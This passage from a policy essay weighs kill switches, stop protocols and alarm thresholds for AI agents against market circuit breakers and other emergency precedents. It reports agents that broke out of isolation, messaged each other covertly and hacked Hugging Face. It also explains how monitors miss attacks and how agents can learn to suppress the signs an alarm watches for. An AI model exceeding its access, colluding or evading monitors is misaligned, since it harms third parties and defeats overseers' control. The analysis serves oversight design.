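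Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that an employee could use the power for sabotage. Under an alternative, staff could only request a pause, and the compliance or risk team would have to review the request quickly, but even a quick review might be too slow. Requiring senior approval to continue a pause beyond the first hour limits the damage that one saboteur can do, though it doesn't prevent repeated pauses. Faked orders are a risk here, as they are with government shutdowns. *The Law of Stop* (2026) adds that an intruder could use a faked order to take control of a system as well as to halt it, so even a one-person stop needs proof of who ordered it.

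If a restart required everyone's agreement, one stubborn or bribed person could keep a useful system off for good. Under a supermajority rule, such as six of nine board members, no single member can force a restart or block one.

The number of people who must agree also has to depend on the harm an action could do, not just on whether it stops or starts a system. For a service that hospitals depend on, a company could reasonably require two people to agree to a shutdown, provided that one person can still pause a single account or function alone. Elem and Talmon's finding that narrow halts worked about as well as broad ones gives this some support, although stolen money is easier to trace than an agent's actions. A rollback doesn't fit neatly into either category because it stops one version and starts another.

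### When a release is urgent

Requiring more people to approve a release than a shutdown is hardest to defend when the release could prevent harm. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its co-founder Thomas Wolf argued that defenders under attack by a leading model need wide access to tools nearly as capable "within hours or even minutes". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* reports that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself. If a board had to meet before defenders could use such a model, the attack might be over before they got access.

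Wolf's company promotes open models, so this conclusion also suits its business, but his point about time is sound. However, his example supports a slightly different conclusion. The model's developer had already made it available, so Hugging Face could use it quickly without anyone having to release anything during the attack.

A defensive update released too quickly can itself cause harm. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers an update to help its software recognise a newly observed method of attack. A fault in the update crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million devices. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment.

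Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but many computers that already had it crashed each time they started. Technicians had to repair large numbers of them by hand, which took days.

More approvals might not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage. According to CrowdStrike's reviews, an automated check had wrongly passed the faulty update, and several managers relying on that check would probably have approved it too. Sending the update to a few computers first would have been more useful. If CrowdStrike had tried it for 15 minutes on 1 percent of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, only about 85,000 would have crashed, and the remaining customers would have received their protection 15 minutes late. After the outage, the company began releasing such updates in stages.

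An AI provider can avoid most of this choice between haste and delay by arranging access for defenders before an attack. Several people would together decide which organisations qualify, which of their staff may use the model and what it may do. The provider would check identities, test the connection and agree on how to log and end the access. During an attack, one person on duty at the provider could switch on an account that others had already approved. This is a form of predelegation, with the advantage that the provider can switch the account off again.

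An organization defending its network can prepare in the same way for an AI agent that needs unusual access rights there. After a rehearsal on computers that nobody depends on, the organization's managers could approve those rights in advance for one part of the network and for four hours at a time. During an attack, the engineer on duty could grant them, but two people would have to agree to extend them.

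Some defenders would still be left out, because attackers choose victims without approved access, and a small hospital is less likely to have applied than a bank. A provider could let an established emergency response team use the team's own approved access on the hospital's behalf, which is quicker than vetting the hospital during an attack. The advice to keep a second model ready applies especially to defenders, since an order to shut down the model behind an attack could disable their own tools too.

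Prepared access therefore removes most of the need to release a model within minutes, though people will still need to decide quickly who may use one. It also leaves very little reason to publish new weights during an attack. A hosted account gives a defender the same model, and the provider can revoke access. A defender that can't send data to an outside provider needs a model on its own computers, and it can install one before the attack if someone has already decided that the model is safe to have there.

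## The case against kill switches and fixed protocols

Stopping an AI system requires some mechanism, whether the decision comes from a fixed rule, an engineer on duty, a government or a board. Any such mechanism can also be used at the wrong time or by the wrong person. Critics of kill switches start from this risk, and they also doubt that a switch would help in the emergencies people fear most.

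### A switch is also a target

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control and locked its operators out by changing the passwords on its own servers. The article, by two lawyers and technologists, argues that a mandatory switch wouldn't solve this problem and would create new risks for infrastructure the US economy depends on.

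O'Grady (2026) argues in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an op-ed for CyberScoop, that if a company can shut a system down remotely, an intruder who gains access to the same controls can too. Banks, power grids and water systems are beginning to rely on AI agents, and defenders lose more often than they win, so a law that requires a switch builds a point of failure into all these services. O'Grady adds that foreign governments will hesitate to run American agents that someone in the United States can turn off.

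The precedent in the title is an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993, with built-in access for the government. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and shut the government out. O'Grady wrongly describes this flaw as one that let unauthorised parties exploit the government's access. Blaze's finding is more a warning about controls that don't work when officials need them than about controls that fall into the wrong hands. O'Grady concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since the chip put the secrecy of messages at risk and a kill switch threatens the availability of a service.

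The danger of a kill switch depends on how much it controls and who can reach it. Companies that host models can already turn off their own servers, so an intruder with enough access could do the same. A legal requirement adds to the danger if it broadens the control or gives more people a way to use it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* leaves the control with the company and gives the government only the power to order its use. This is safer than giving the government direct control, though someone could still forge an order.

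Narrower kill switches make it less likely that all customers lose service at once, though they may not reduce the average number who lose it each year. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers and a single credential that can stop all their agents, with a 1 percent chance each year that somebody steals and uses it. On average, ten customers a year lose service, but in practice most years have no failures and then everyone is stopped at once. If the provider instead creates a separate credential for each customer, and each carries the same 1 percent risk, the average is still ten, but the failures are scattered. If the customers are hospitals, patients can go elsewhere when one hospital's system fails, but not when every hospital's system fails. This benefit depends on the provider not keeping all 1,000 credentials in the same place.

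Making a switch reliable can also make it easier to abuse. OpenAI's Control Room stops every job if somebody tampers with it, which suits research. In a service that hospitals rely on, the same design would let an attacker cause an outage by breaking the switch. The critics are right to worry about such a design in critical infrastructure, but their objection doesn't apply to an engineer's power to pause one storage agent.

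### Who stops what, and when

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier object instead that lawmakers haven't settled who may stop what, or on what grounds. They wrote in October 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI systems had acted outside their developers' control. A poll they cite found that six in ten US adults thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and that half wanted development to pause. Legislators responding to that much fear may well grant emergency powers before working out their limits.

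The complaint applies more to some proposals than to others. The *AI Kill Switch Act* names the official who would give the order, while the published summary of California's recommendations mentions only "the state". Deciding what a shutdown would cover is harder than deciding who orders it. An order to shut down "the model" could mean one attacking agent, every agent that runs on the same weights, or versions that customers have adapted and host themselves. An engineer who receives the order at night has to guess which is meant or use up some of the few minutes available calling someone to ask.

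An order to cut off some users can shut an AI system down for everyone if the company cannot apply it selectively. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic had no way to verify its users' nationality on that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide.

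The same order supplies the best reply to Klaassen and Frazier, because the department acted under existing export control law. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein concludes that the US government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent framework for when to use it or by what standard. If he is right, rejecting a vague new bill still leaves officials with a kill switch, one that nobody designed for the purpose. A statute that named the official, the scope and the conditions would be an improvement even if imperfectly worded, but only if it also stopped officials from using the older power whenever the new conditions were inconvenient.

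### A switch in one country

The British government rejected a national kill switch. Alex Sobel's May amendment to a cybersecurity bill would have let a minister order data centres in the UK to shut down as a last resort during an AI emergency. The campaign group ControlAI, which published *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, helped to propose it. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat in the House of Lords, later proposed another amendment to the bill, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

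On 11 September the Cabinet Office, the department that leads on AI safety, replied to a call for a kill switch that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). It explained that blocking models in Britain wouldn't prevent anyone from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is far more worried about AI than most ministers, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect people in Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

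This reasoning is sound for an attack launched from servers abroad. It is weaker if the attacking system runs in a British data centre, because an order to that data centre could stop the attack, though other countries might get much of the benefit. It is also weaker if a foreign model goes wrong inside a British hospital, because the hospital can disconnect the model wherever its developer is.

The government was already seeking a power that could cover the hospital case. In August, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) described proposals to let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors, including health, energy and water, to restrict a supplier's products or disable equipment already installed. The minister would act on national security grounds, using a power adapted from one that Britain used against Huawei's telephone equipment.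 The minister would not have to send the supplier a copy of the order. That secrecy would be a handicap in an AI emergency, because a developer that doesn't know about an order can't point out that it rests on a mistake.

Supporters of a switch accept that one country acting alone isn't enough. Sobel presented a separate bill on 8 September to ban the development of superintelligent AI, and *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was meant as a first step towards international rules. PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* makes a similar case for British leadership. Their answer to the Cabinet Office is, in effect, that some country has to go first. But going first gives Britain no protection until other countries follow, above all the United States, where a single order in June cut off users around the world.

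The government has since taken some steps to prepare for emergencies, without accepting a kill switch. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. The same day, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, the Cabinet Office (2026) promised to consider stronger legal protection against systems that evade human oversight, and warned that an incident with AI agents could spread faster and further than the incidents governments usually plan for.

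Later that month ministers proposed a further clause. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as a broad power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, with sanctions for those that refuse. Smith objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and can't risk deterring their developers. He cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had already delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the US. By December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was making much the same point about AI laws in general. He warned the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*.

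The Cabinet Office argued in September that a switch wouldn't work. Reynolds and Smith fear that regulation would do too much harm even if a switch did work, because the country depends on foreign developers. Their objection is much weaker for a power that ministers could use only in an emergency, because a developer loses little by releasing a model in a country that will probably never block it.

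### Emergencies nobody planned for

A protocol can also do harm when everyone follows it. Whoever writes it has certain emergencies in mind, and the real one may require a different response. People may follow the protocol anyway, because departing from it takes courage and could get them fired.

This happened in London on 14 June 2017, when a fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats, killed 72 people. The fire brigade's standard advice to residents was to stay in their flats, because the walls and floors of such a building normally keep a fire from spreading. At Grenfell the fire climbed the outside cladding. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019) found that commanders should have ordered an evacuation between 01:30 and 01:50, which would probably have saved lives. The commanders withdrew the advice at 02:47, almost two hours after the first emergency call.

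An automatic stop for an AI agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the storage agent is moving the archive to new servers, and it deletes each batch of records from the old servers before it finishes writing that batch to the new ones. This looks like mass deletion to anyone watching the old servers. A rule that shuts the agent down at once would destroy the batch in its memory, which it would otherwise have saved within a minute or so.

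A protocol can fix who decides and leave open what that person decides. This is the usual reply, and a good one, but Grenfell shows that it isn't enough. The brigade had an incident commander throughout, and Andrew Roe withdrew the advice to stay put within minutes of taking over that role. But the inquiry found that the earlier commanders had no training in recognising when a tower needed evacuating, and that staying put had become "an article of faith" in the brigade. People need to know what a rule is for to know when to depart from it. The engineer with the half-moved archive would at least know what to check if her instruction were "pause the agent so that no more records are lost" rather than just "pause the agent".

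When a machine applies the rule, nobody is there to notice that it no longer fits the situation, so the choice of what the rule does matters more. A rule that blocked further deletions but let the agent finish writing would protect the archive in both versions of the story.

Leaving the decision to an official's judgment also can't help if the protocol doesn't cover the emergency. O'Grady points out that the *AI Kill Switch Act* covers systems based on a company's revenue and computing power, and that neither is a good measure of how dangerous a rogue agent is. The official the bill puts in charge would have no power under it over a small company's agent.

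### Whether a stop makes people careless

The remaining objection is that people who trust a last-minute stop will put less effort into preventing emergencies. The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic version of this argument in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that US drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, and that the resulting deaths offset the lives the cars should have saved.

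A stop can increase expected damage if it makes a company careless enough. Let *p* be the chance that an agent goes wrong, *D* the damage it would then do if nobody stopped it, and *q* the chance that the stop fails. If a successful stop prevents all the damage, the expected damage is *p* × *D* without a stop and *p* × *q* × *D* with one. A stop that fails one time in five therefore cuts expected damage by 80 percent if nothing else changes. But suppose the company relies on the stop and tests its agents less, which doubles *p*, and gives them three times as much access, which triples *D*. Expected damage is then 2 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.2 times what it was before the company had a stop.

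The less reliable a stop is, the less carelessness it takes to cancel its benefit. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. Axios reports that the monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight attacks every time. A stop triggered by those monitors would have failed in more than half of the trials, so doubling an agent's access would cancel the stop's whole benefit. However, Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so ordinary faults may be easier to catch.

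There is little evidence on whether companies do become careless. No published study seems to have measured whether AI developers spend less on prevention once they can stop their systems quickly. Evidence from road safety weighs against Peltzman's strong claim. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belts saved lives, and they found no significant sign that people who wore them drove less carefully. But drivers risk their own lives, while much of the harm from an AI system would fall on people outside the company, so companies may have less reason to stay careful.

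The closest example in AI is the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and trusted an isolated test environment to contain its agents. The break-in shows that trusting a single barrier can be harmful, but that barrier was isolation rather than a kill switch, so the episode doesn't show that kill switches cause such trust.

Both op-eds recommend that legislators concentrate on prevention instead. The Washington Examiner article recommends rigorous testing, secure design and resilience, and O'Grady prefers mandatory attempts to break systems before release, stronger security requirements and clear rules on liability. These measures are compatible with having a stop. An August article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu presents the *AI Kill Switch Act* alongside the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to manage and assess risks before release. But legislators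 have limited time, and they may be tempted to pass a kill switch law and treat the problem as solved. Inside a company, stops and prevention can support each other, as when a Toyota worker halts the line and the factory then looks for the cause of the defect. A company that investigates every stop, including the false ones, learns where its prevention is failing.

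## Do fixed triggers fire at the right moment?

Some critics fear that a stop will come at the wrong time, and calculation can partly address this concern. A trigger that reacts to slight evidence causes many false stops, while one that requires strong evidence causes late ones. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common the danger is.

### How sure one must be

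Stopping has a lower expected harm than continuing when *p*, the probability that the danger is real, exceeds *F* / (*F* + *L*), where *F* is the harm from a false stop and *L* is the harm that a late stop allows. The same threshold applies to OpenAI's 30-minute rule. At the threshold, the expected harm from stopping, (1 − *p*) × *F*, equals the expected harm from continuing, *p* × *L*.

If a late stop does 100 times as much harm as a false one, the threshold for stopping is a 1/101 chance of harm, or about 1 percent. An engineer who follows this rule will rightly stop systems that have a 98 percent chance of being harmless. A long record of false stops therefore doesn't prove that someone set the trigger badly.

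*L* includes only the harm the stop can still prevent. If half the damage is done by the time the stop takes effect, *L* falls from 100 times *F* to 50 times *F*, and the threshold rises to about 2 percent.

### An alarm for a rare danger

Nobody can observe *p* directly. Operators see an alarm, and they can easily overestimate how likely danger is when it goes off. Suppose a company runs agents 10,000 times a day and one run in 100,000 is dangerous, an average of one every ten days. Its alarm goes off in 99 percent of dangerous runs and 0.1 percent of harmless ones.

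| | Runs per day | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| Harmless | 9,999.9 | 10.0 |

Of roughly 10.1 alarms a day, 0.099 are correct, so about 99 in 100 are false. The alarm is still very informative, since danger is nearly a thousand times more likely when it sounds than on average. Most alarms are false because danger is so rare.

Whether 1 percent is enough depends on what the alarm triggers. Suppose a dangerous run would do $10 million of harm, and either pausing that run or shutting down every agent worldwide would prevent all of it. A needless pause would waste $10,000 of work, while a needless shutdown would cost $1 million.

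| Response to every alarm | *L* as a multiple of *F* | Threshold | Cost of false stops per day | Harm prevented per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | 1,000 | 0.1% | $100,000 | $990,000 |
| Shut down everywhere | 10 | 9.1% | $10 million | $990,000 |

The benefit of the pause is about ten times its cost, while the benefit of the shutdown is only about a tenth of its cost. A company that shut down everywhere at each alarm would also be doing so ten times a day, and could hardly keep its service running.

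To justify the shutdown, the company would need an alarm with a tenth as many false positives, or a second check. If a second, equally accurate monitor also raised the alarm, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the chance of real danger would rise to about 91 percent. Two monitors from one company probably make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but it could be much lower and still exceed 9 percent. The company can therefore pause the run at the first alarm and do the second check before considering any wider action.

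Companies have little data on how rare dangerous runs are, yet the right trigger depends on it. If one run in 1,000 were dangerous, as might happen in a security test with some safeguards off, half of the same alarm's alerts would be correct, and a single alert would justify a shutdown. One fixed rule for both such tests and ordinary customer service would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

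### When waiting is worth something

The formula treats the choice as final, but people can often wait and learn more, and sometimes only one of the two options lets them change their minds. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied this problem for wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A developer can build on preserved land later, but nobody can restore wilderness once it has been built on. Preserving the land now therefore has extra value, because people may learn how much they want the wilderness before they decide whether to build. Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974).

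Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

Publishing a model's weights meets the first two conditions. Suppose publication would bring $10 million of benefits if the model is safe and $60 million of harm if it isn't, and the company puts the chance of harm at 10 percent. Publishing today is worth 0.9 × $10 million − 0.1 × $60 million, or $3 million. Now suppose a month of tests would settle whether the model is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefits to $9.5 million. The company would then publish only a safe model, so waiting would be worth 0.9 × $9.5 million, or $8.55 million. If the company learned nothing from the tests, publishing after a month would be worth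 0.9 × $9.5 million − 0.1 × $60 million, or $2.55 million. The quasi-option value is the $6 million difference between waiting and learning the answer, and waiting and learning nothing.

For most AI emergencies this reasoning favours stopping early, because an operator can restart a paused agent but can't bring back a deleted archive. A short pause also lowers the chance of danger needed to justify stopping. If abandoning a job costs $10,000 and a late stop costs $1 million, that threshold is about 1 percent. If a ten-minute pause costs $100 and is long enough to find out what the agent is doing, the threshold falls to 0.01 percent.

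The same reasoning favours delay when stopping cannot be undone. A company that suspects a model is dangerous can take it offline today and decide next month whether to erase the weights. If an agent is partway through moving records and its memory holds the only copy, the operator should let it finish writing them before ending the task, unless it is doing worse damage meanwhile. Sometimes both choices are irreversible, as when a hospital's system may be giving wrong doses but patients would die without it. Waiting then has no automatic advantage, and the decision again depends on *p*, *F* and *L*.

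Waiting also has no value if no new information will arrive in time. The engineer who kept waiting one more minute for ambiguous logs to become clear lost time without learning anything new.

### Four trading days in China

These calculations assume that the trigger doesn't make the emergency more likely. Regulators had reason to doubt that assumption after what happened in China's stock market in January 2016.

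The CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, fell by 45 percent between June and August 2015. From 1 January 2016, trading stopped for 15 minutes if the index moved 5 percent from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 percent. Jian, Zhu and colleagues give the times of the halts in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*.

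| Date | Index down 5 percent | Halt due to end | Index down 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 1:12 p.m. | 1:27 p.m. | 1:33 p.m. |
| 7 January | 9:42 a.m. | 9:57 a.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

On 7 January investors could trade for only about 13 minutes all day. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker from the next morning, after four trading days in use. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but conceded that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

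The limits were clearly too tight for such a volatile market. BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, noted that they would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer alone. They were also too close together, since a little more bad news can turn a 5 percent fall into a 7 percent one.

The United States had a similar experience on 27 October 1997, the only day its original circuit breaker halted trading. Trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow fell 350 points, or 4.5 percent. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the Dow was down 550 points for the day, about 7 percent, and the market closed early. Regulators later set much wider limits, and the first two are now six percentage points apart.

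### Whether a limit draws prices towards it

Many people in China blamed the circuit breaker for the falls that set it off. Traders who expect a halt sell early so that they won't be stuck with their shares, which pushes the price down to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect, which the finance scholar Avanidhar Subrahmanyam proposed in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994).

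*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows mathematically that this can happen even in a market where nobody panics and everyone has the same information. Its model has two groups of investors, one more optimistic than the other. The optimists normally borrow money to buy extra shares, which is safe enough while they can sell quickly. Once the market closes they can't sell, and a further fall could bankrupt them, so they have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money before the halt. The only buyers are the pessimists, who will pay only a price that matches their gloomier view.

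In the main numerical example, a 5 percent fall closes the market for the rest of the day. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility (the typical size of price swings) reaches 6 percent at the limit, compared with at most about 3.2 percent without a circuit breaker, and the share price is up to 1.2 percent lower than it would be without one. Three quarters of the way through, a closure would be shorter, so volatility at the limit is 4.5 percent and the price gap is at most 0.3 percent. The breaker does make very large falls within a single day rarer.

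A regulator could test a proposed limit by counting how often past prices would have crossed it. But if the market had no circuit breaker at the time, the model implies that this count will understate how often the new breaker will halt trading, because no trader was hurrying to get out before a halt. By this reasoning, even BOFIT's count of 20 suspensions in one summer was probably too low.

*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) also finds, in a different model, that the mere existence of a limit attracts the price to it. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) concludes that a badly calibrated breaker can cause the rush to sell that it was meant to prevent.

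Evidence from real markets is more divided. In the published version of the Dark Side paper, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) tested the model on trading in S&P 500 futures. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they measured how far the market was from the nearest limit at each moment between 2013 and 2020. As the distance shrank, trading and volatility rose and sharp falls became more likely, and volatility rose faster close to the limit. The model predicts this pattern, but markets usually become more volatile in a steep fall anyway, so a comparison with a similar fall without a limit would help.

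Jian and colleagues had such a comparison for China. They looked for sudden jumps in the minute-by-minute price of CSI 300 futures. In the ten trading days before the breaker began, they found jumps in 13 of 2,700 minutes, or 0.48 percent. While it was in force, they found jumps in 10 of 624 minutes, or 1.60 percent, and the average jump was more than twice as large. Jumps also became more likely as the index approached the limit. In another period, when the index fell just as far without a breaker in force, being close to the 5 percent level did not affect the likelihood of jumps.

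This is the best direct evidence for a magnet effect, but it rests on ten jumps in four days. Two other signs the researchers checked, the chance of a further price fall and ordinary volatility, stayed about the same near the limit. They found no major economic news in those four days, but BOFIT notes that a six-month ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire, which could also explain the selling. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices slower to reflect what investors knew. This suggests the halts were unhelpful, which is a weaker claim than that they caused the fall.

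Other studies found no magnet effect. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short interruptions on two large European trading venues. Trading slowed as prices neared the limit, and falling prices began to recover. This held whether or not traders knew where the limit was.

The four American trading halts of March 2020 can support either side. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the World Federation of Exchanges, reports that traders held back just before the halts rather than rushing to sell. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy found that prices fell faster as they neared the limit, but cautioned that it was hard to know what would have happened without a limit. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but that investors bought more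 of the shares that had fallen most. Hui Chen, who co-wrote the Dark Side paper, told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of breaking down and would probably have been fine without the halts.

The length of the halt may explain much of the disagreement. A trader loses little by being unable to sell for a few minutes, as in Clapham's sample, but could lose a lot if the market closes until the next day, as in the model and at China's 7 percent limit. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, but it fits the studies better than a general claim that limits attract prices or that they don't.

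### 1,278 halts in one day

On 24 August 2015, many triggers acted at once in the US stock market. Share prices dropped steeply at the opening because of fears about the Chinese economy. The S&P 500 did not fall the 7 percent needed for a market-wide halt, but the price bands on individual securities produced 1,278 separate halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

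Many of the halts hit exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and are themselves traded like a share. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016), two economists at the SEC, found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs paused at least once. In the sample of 926 that they analysed closely, 231 paused, and 180 of those first paused in the opening 15 minutes, when the bands were twice their normal width. The funds with the largest surges in trading were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and the funds whose supply of waiting orders had shrunk most were five times as likely as those where it had shrunk least.

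The trouble arose partly because one safeguard interfered with another. An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, the New York Stock Exchange's own rules against sharp falls kept nearly half of those shares from trading at the opening. With no current prices for the shares, ETF prices fell freely until they reached their bands.

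A delayed opening can also distort the index used by the market-wide rule. The MWCB Working Group explains that the S&P 500 updates as each of its shares begins trading. If many haven't opened, the index still uses yesterday's prices for them and may understate a fall that would justify halting all trading.

The halts worked, according to the ICI, the fund industry's trade association, but reopening trading did not go as well. A year later the exchanges were still working to make their halts and reopenings consistent, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016).

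AI agents that depend on one another could produce a similar chain. Suppose one agent checks customers' addresses and 50 others use its answers. If a trigger pauses the first agent, the others may start making errors or repeating their requests, and their own triggers may then pause them for behaving abnormally. Testing each trigger separately would not reveal this. The company would have to rehearse pausing the first agent while the other 50 are running, and set their triggers to allow for missing answers for a while.

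### When the monitored system can learn the limit

The magnet effect occurs only when people can see a stop coming and would lose something if they were still inside when it happened. Pausing one storage agent traps nobody, so no rush should follow. Shutting down a service that thousands of companies use is more like closing a stock market. If customers could see that the service was nearing a limit on unusual traffic, they might hurry to finish their jobs and copy out their data, and the extra traffic could push the service over the limit. A provider can weaken this incentive by promising customers access to their stored data during a shutdown.

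China's mistake in choosing its limits applies more directly to AI agents. A company should know how much an agent's activity varies on ordinary days before it sets a cap, and should leave a wide gap between the level that pauses one agent and the level that stops them all. It should treat the first caps as provisional, because users and agents may behave differently once the caps exist. Chen advised regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to compare its actions with what somebody asked it to do.

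A more serious difference from markets is that an AI agent may itself adapt to the limit, whereas a share index can't respond to a circuit breaker, although the traders behind it can. The agent might learn where the limit is from its instructions, or from training in which runs that cross it end early and earn no reward. Training would then favour whatever behaviour stays below the limit, even if the agent had no intention to deceive.

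An agent learning to stay under a limit is harmless, even welcome, if the limit applies to the harm itself. If it stays under 1,000 deletions an hour, it deletes fewer records. But many alarms respond to signs of danger, such as suspicious reasoning, and an agent can learn to show fewer signs without becoming any safer.

The company with 10,000 runs a day would have trouble noticing that its alarm had got worse. Suppose the alarm used to catch 99 percent of dangerous runs and now catches only half. It used to miss one dangerous run every 1,000 days, and now it misses one every 20 days. But the number of alarms falls only from about 10.10 a day to 10.05, because nearly all of them are false. The staff would still see about ten alarms a day and conclude that the monitoring worked as well as before.

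Keeping the limit secret gives only partial protection, since repeated stops can reveal it to whoever trains the agent's successor, and customers need some idea of what will interrupt their work. A company can instead keep the alarm's results out of training, so that it doesn't reward models for avoiding the alarm. It can also stage dangerous runs in a closed environment and count how many the alarm catches, as Anthropic did with its 40 simulated attacks. A company that relied on real cases alone would need most of a year to collect 30 at a rate of one every ten days, and it would never learn about those that both the alarm and the staff missed.

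## Do people who may stop a system do so in time?

The case for giving authority to the person on duty assumes that people who are allowed to stop a system will do so when they have good reason to. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of that assumption because OpenAI has published what its staff noticed beforehand and what they did about it.

### Eight weeks at OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models as agents. Many of the agents were not allowed to use the internet or contact one another. They could fetch software through an internal service, and some also used it to leave each other messages and get online. OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May and the first internet access through the service to 26 May. Its staff then had several chances to step in.

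| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no stop |
| 27 June | On-call responders traced an alert to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation | They advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the service | They took it offline that day |
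| 7 July | A rebuilt service was running, with the known weaknesses blocked | Staff resumed the evaluations |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC flagged unusual use of the service's credentials | Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face | Staff blocked the evaluation entirely and told Hugging Face |

The restart on 7 July went wrong almost at once, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July. On 11 July they ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and the attack lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

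In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack for METR from the agents' messages and reasoning. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The number of agents on the main message board grew from one to more than 50 within a few hours.

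OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents at any point during the attack, but they didn't know it was under way and did not end it. Many of the agents' runs finished at the same moment around the start of 12 July, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

### A real alarm that looked minor

The decision on 27 June is the most instructive, because the responders had already done much of the investigation. They had confirmed that the alert was real, traced it to a particular evaluation and learned that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move around the network, but they judged that this was no reason to stop.

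That judgement looks poor even without hindsight. Staff can repeat an evaluation, so stopping this one unnecessarily would have done little harm, and by the earlier estimate a 1 percent chance of a break-in at another company would have justified a pause. The responders may have thought the chance was lower. Test agents often misbehave in small ways, and people who have watched many such episodes end harmlessly tend to expect the next one to end harmlessly too.

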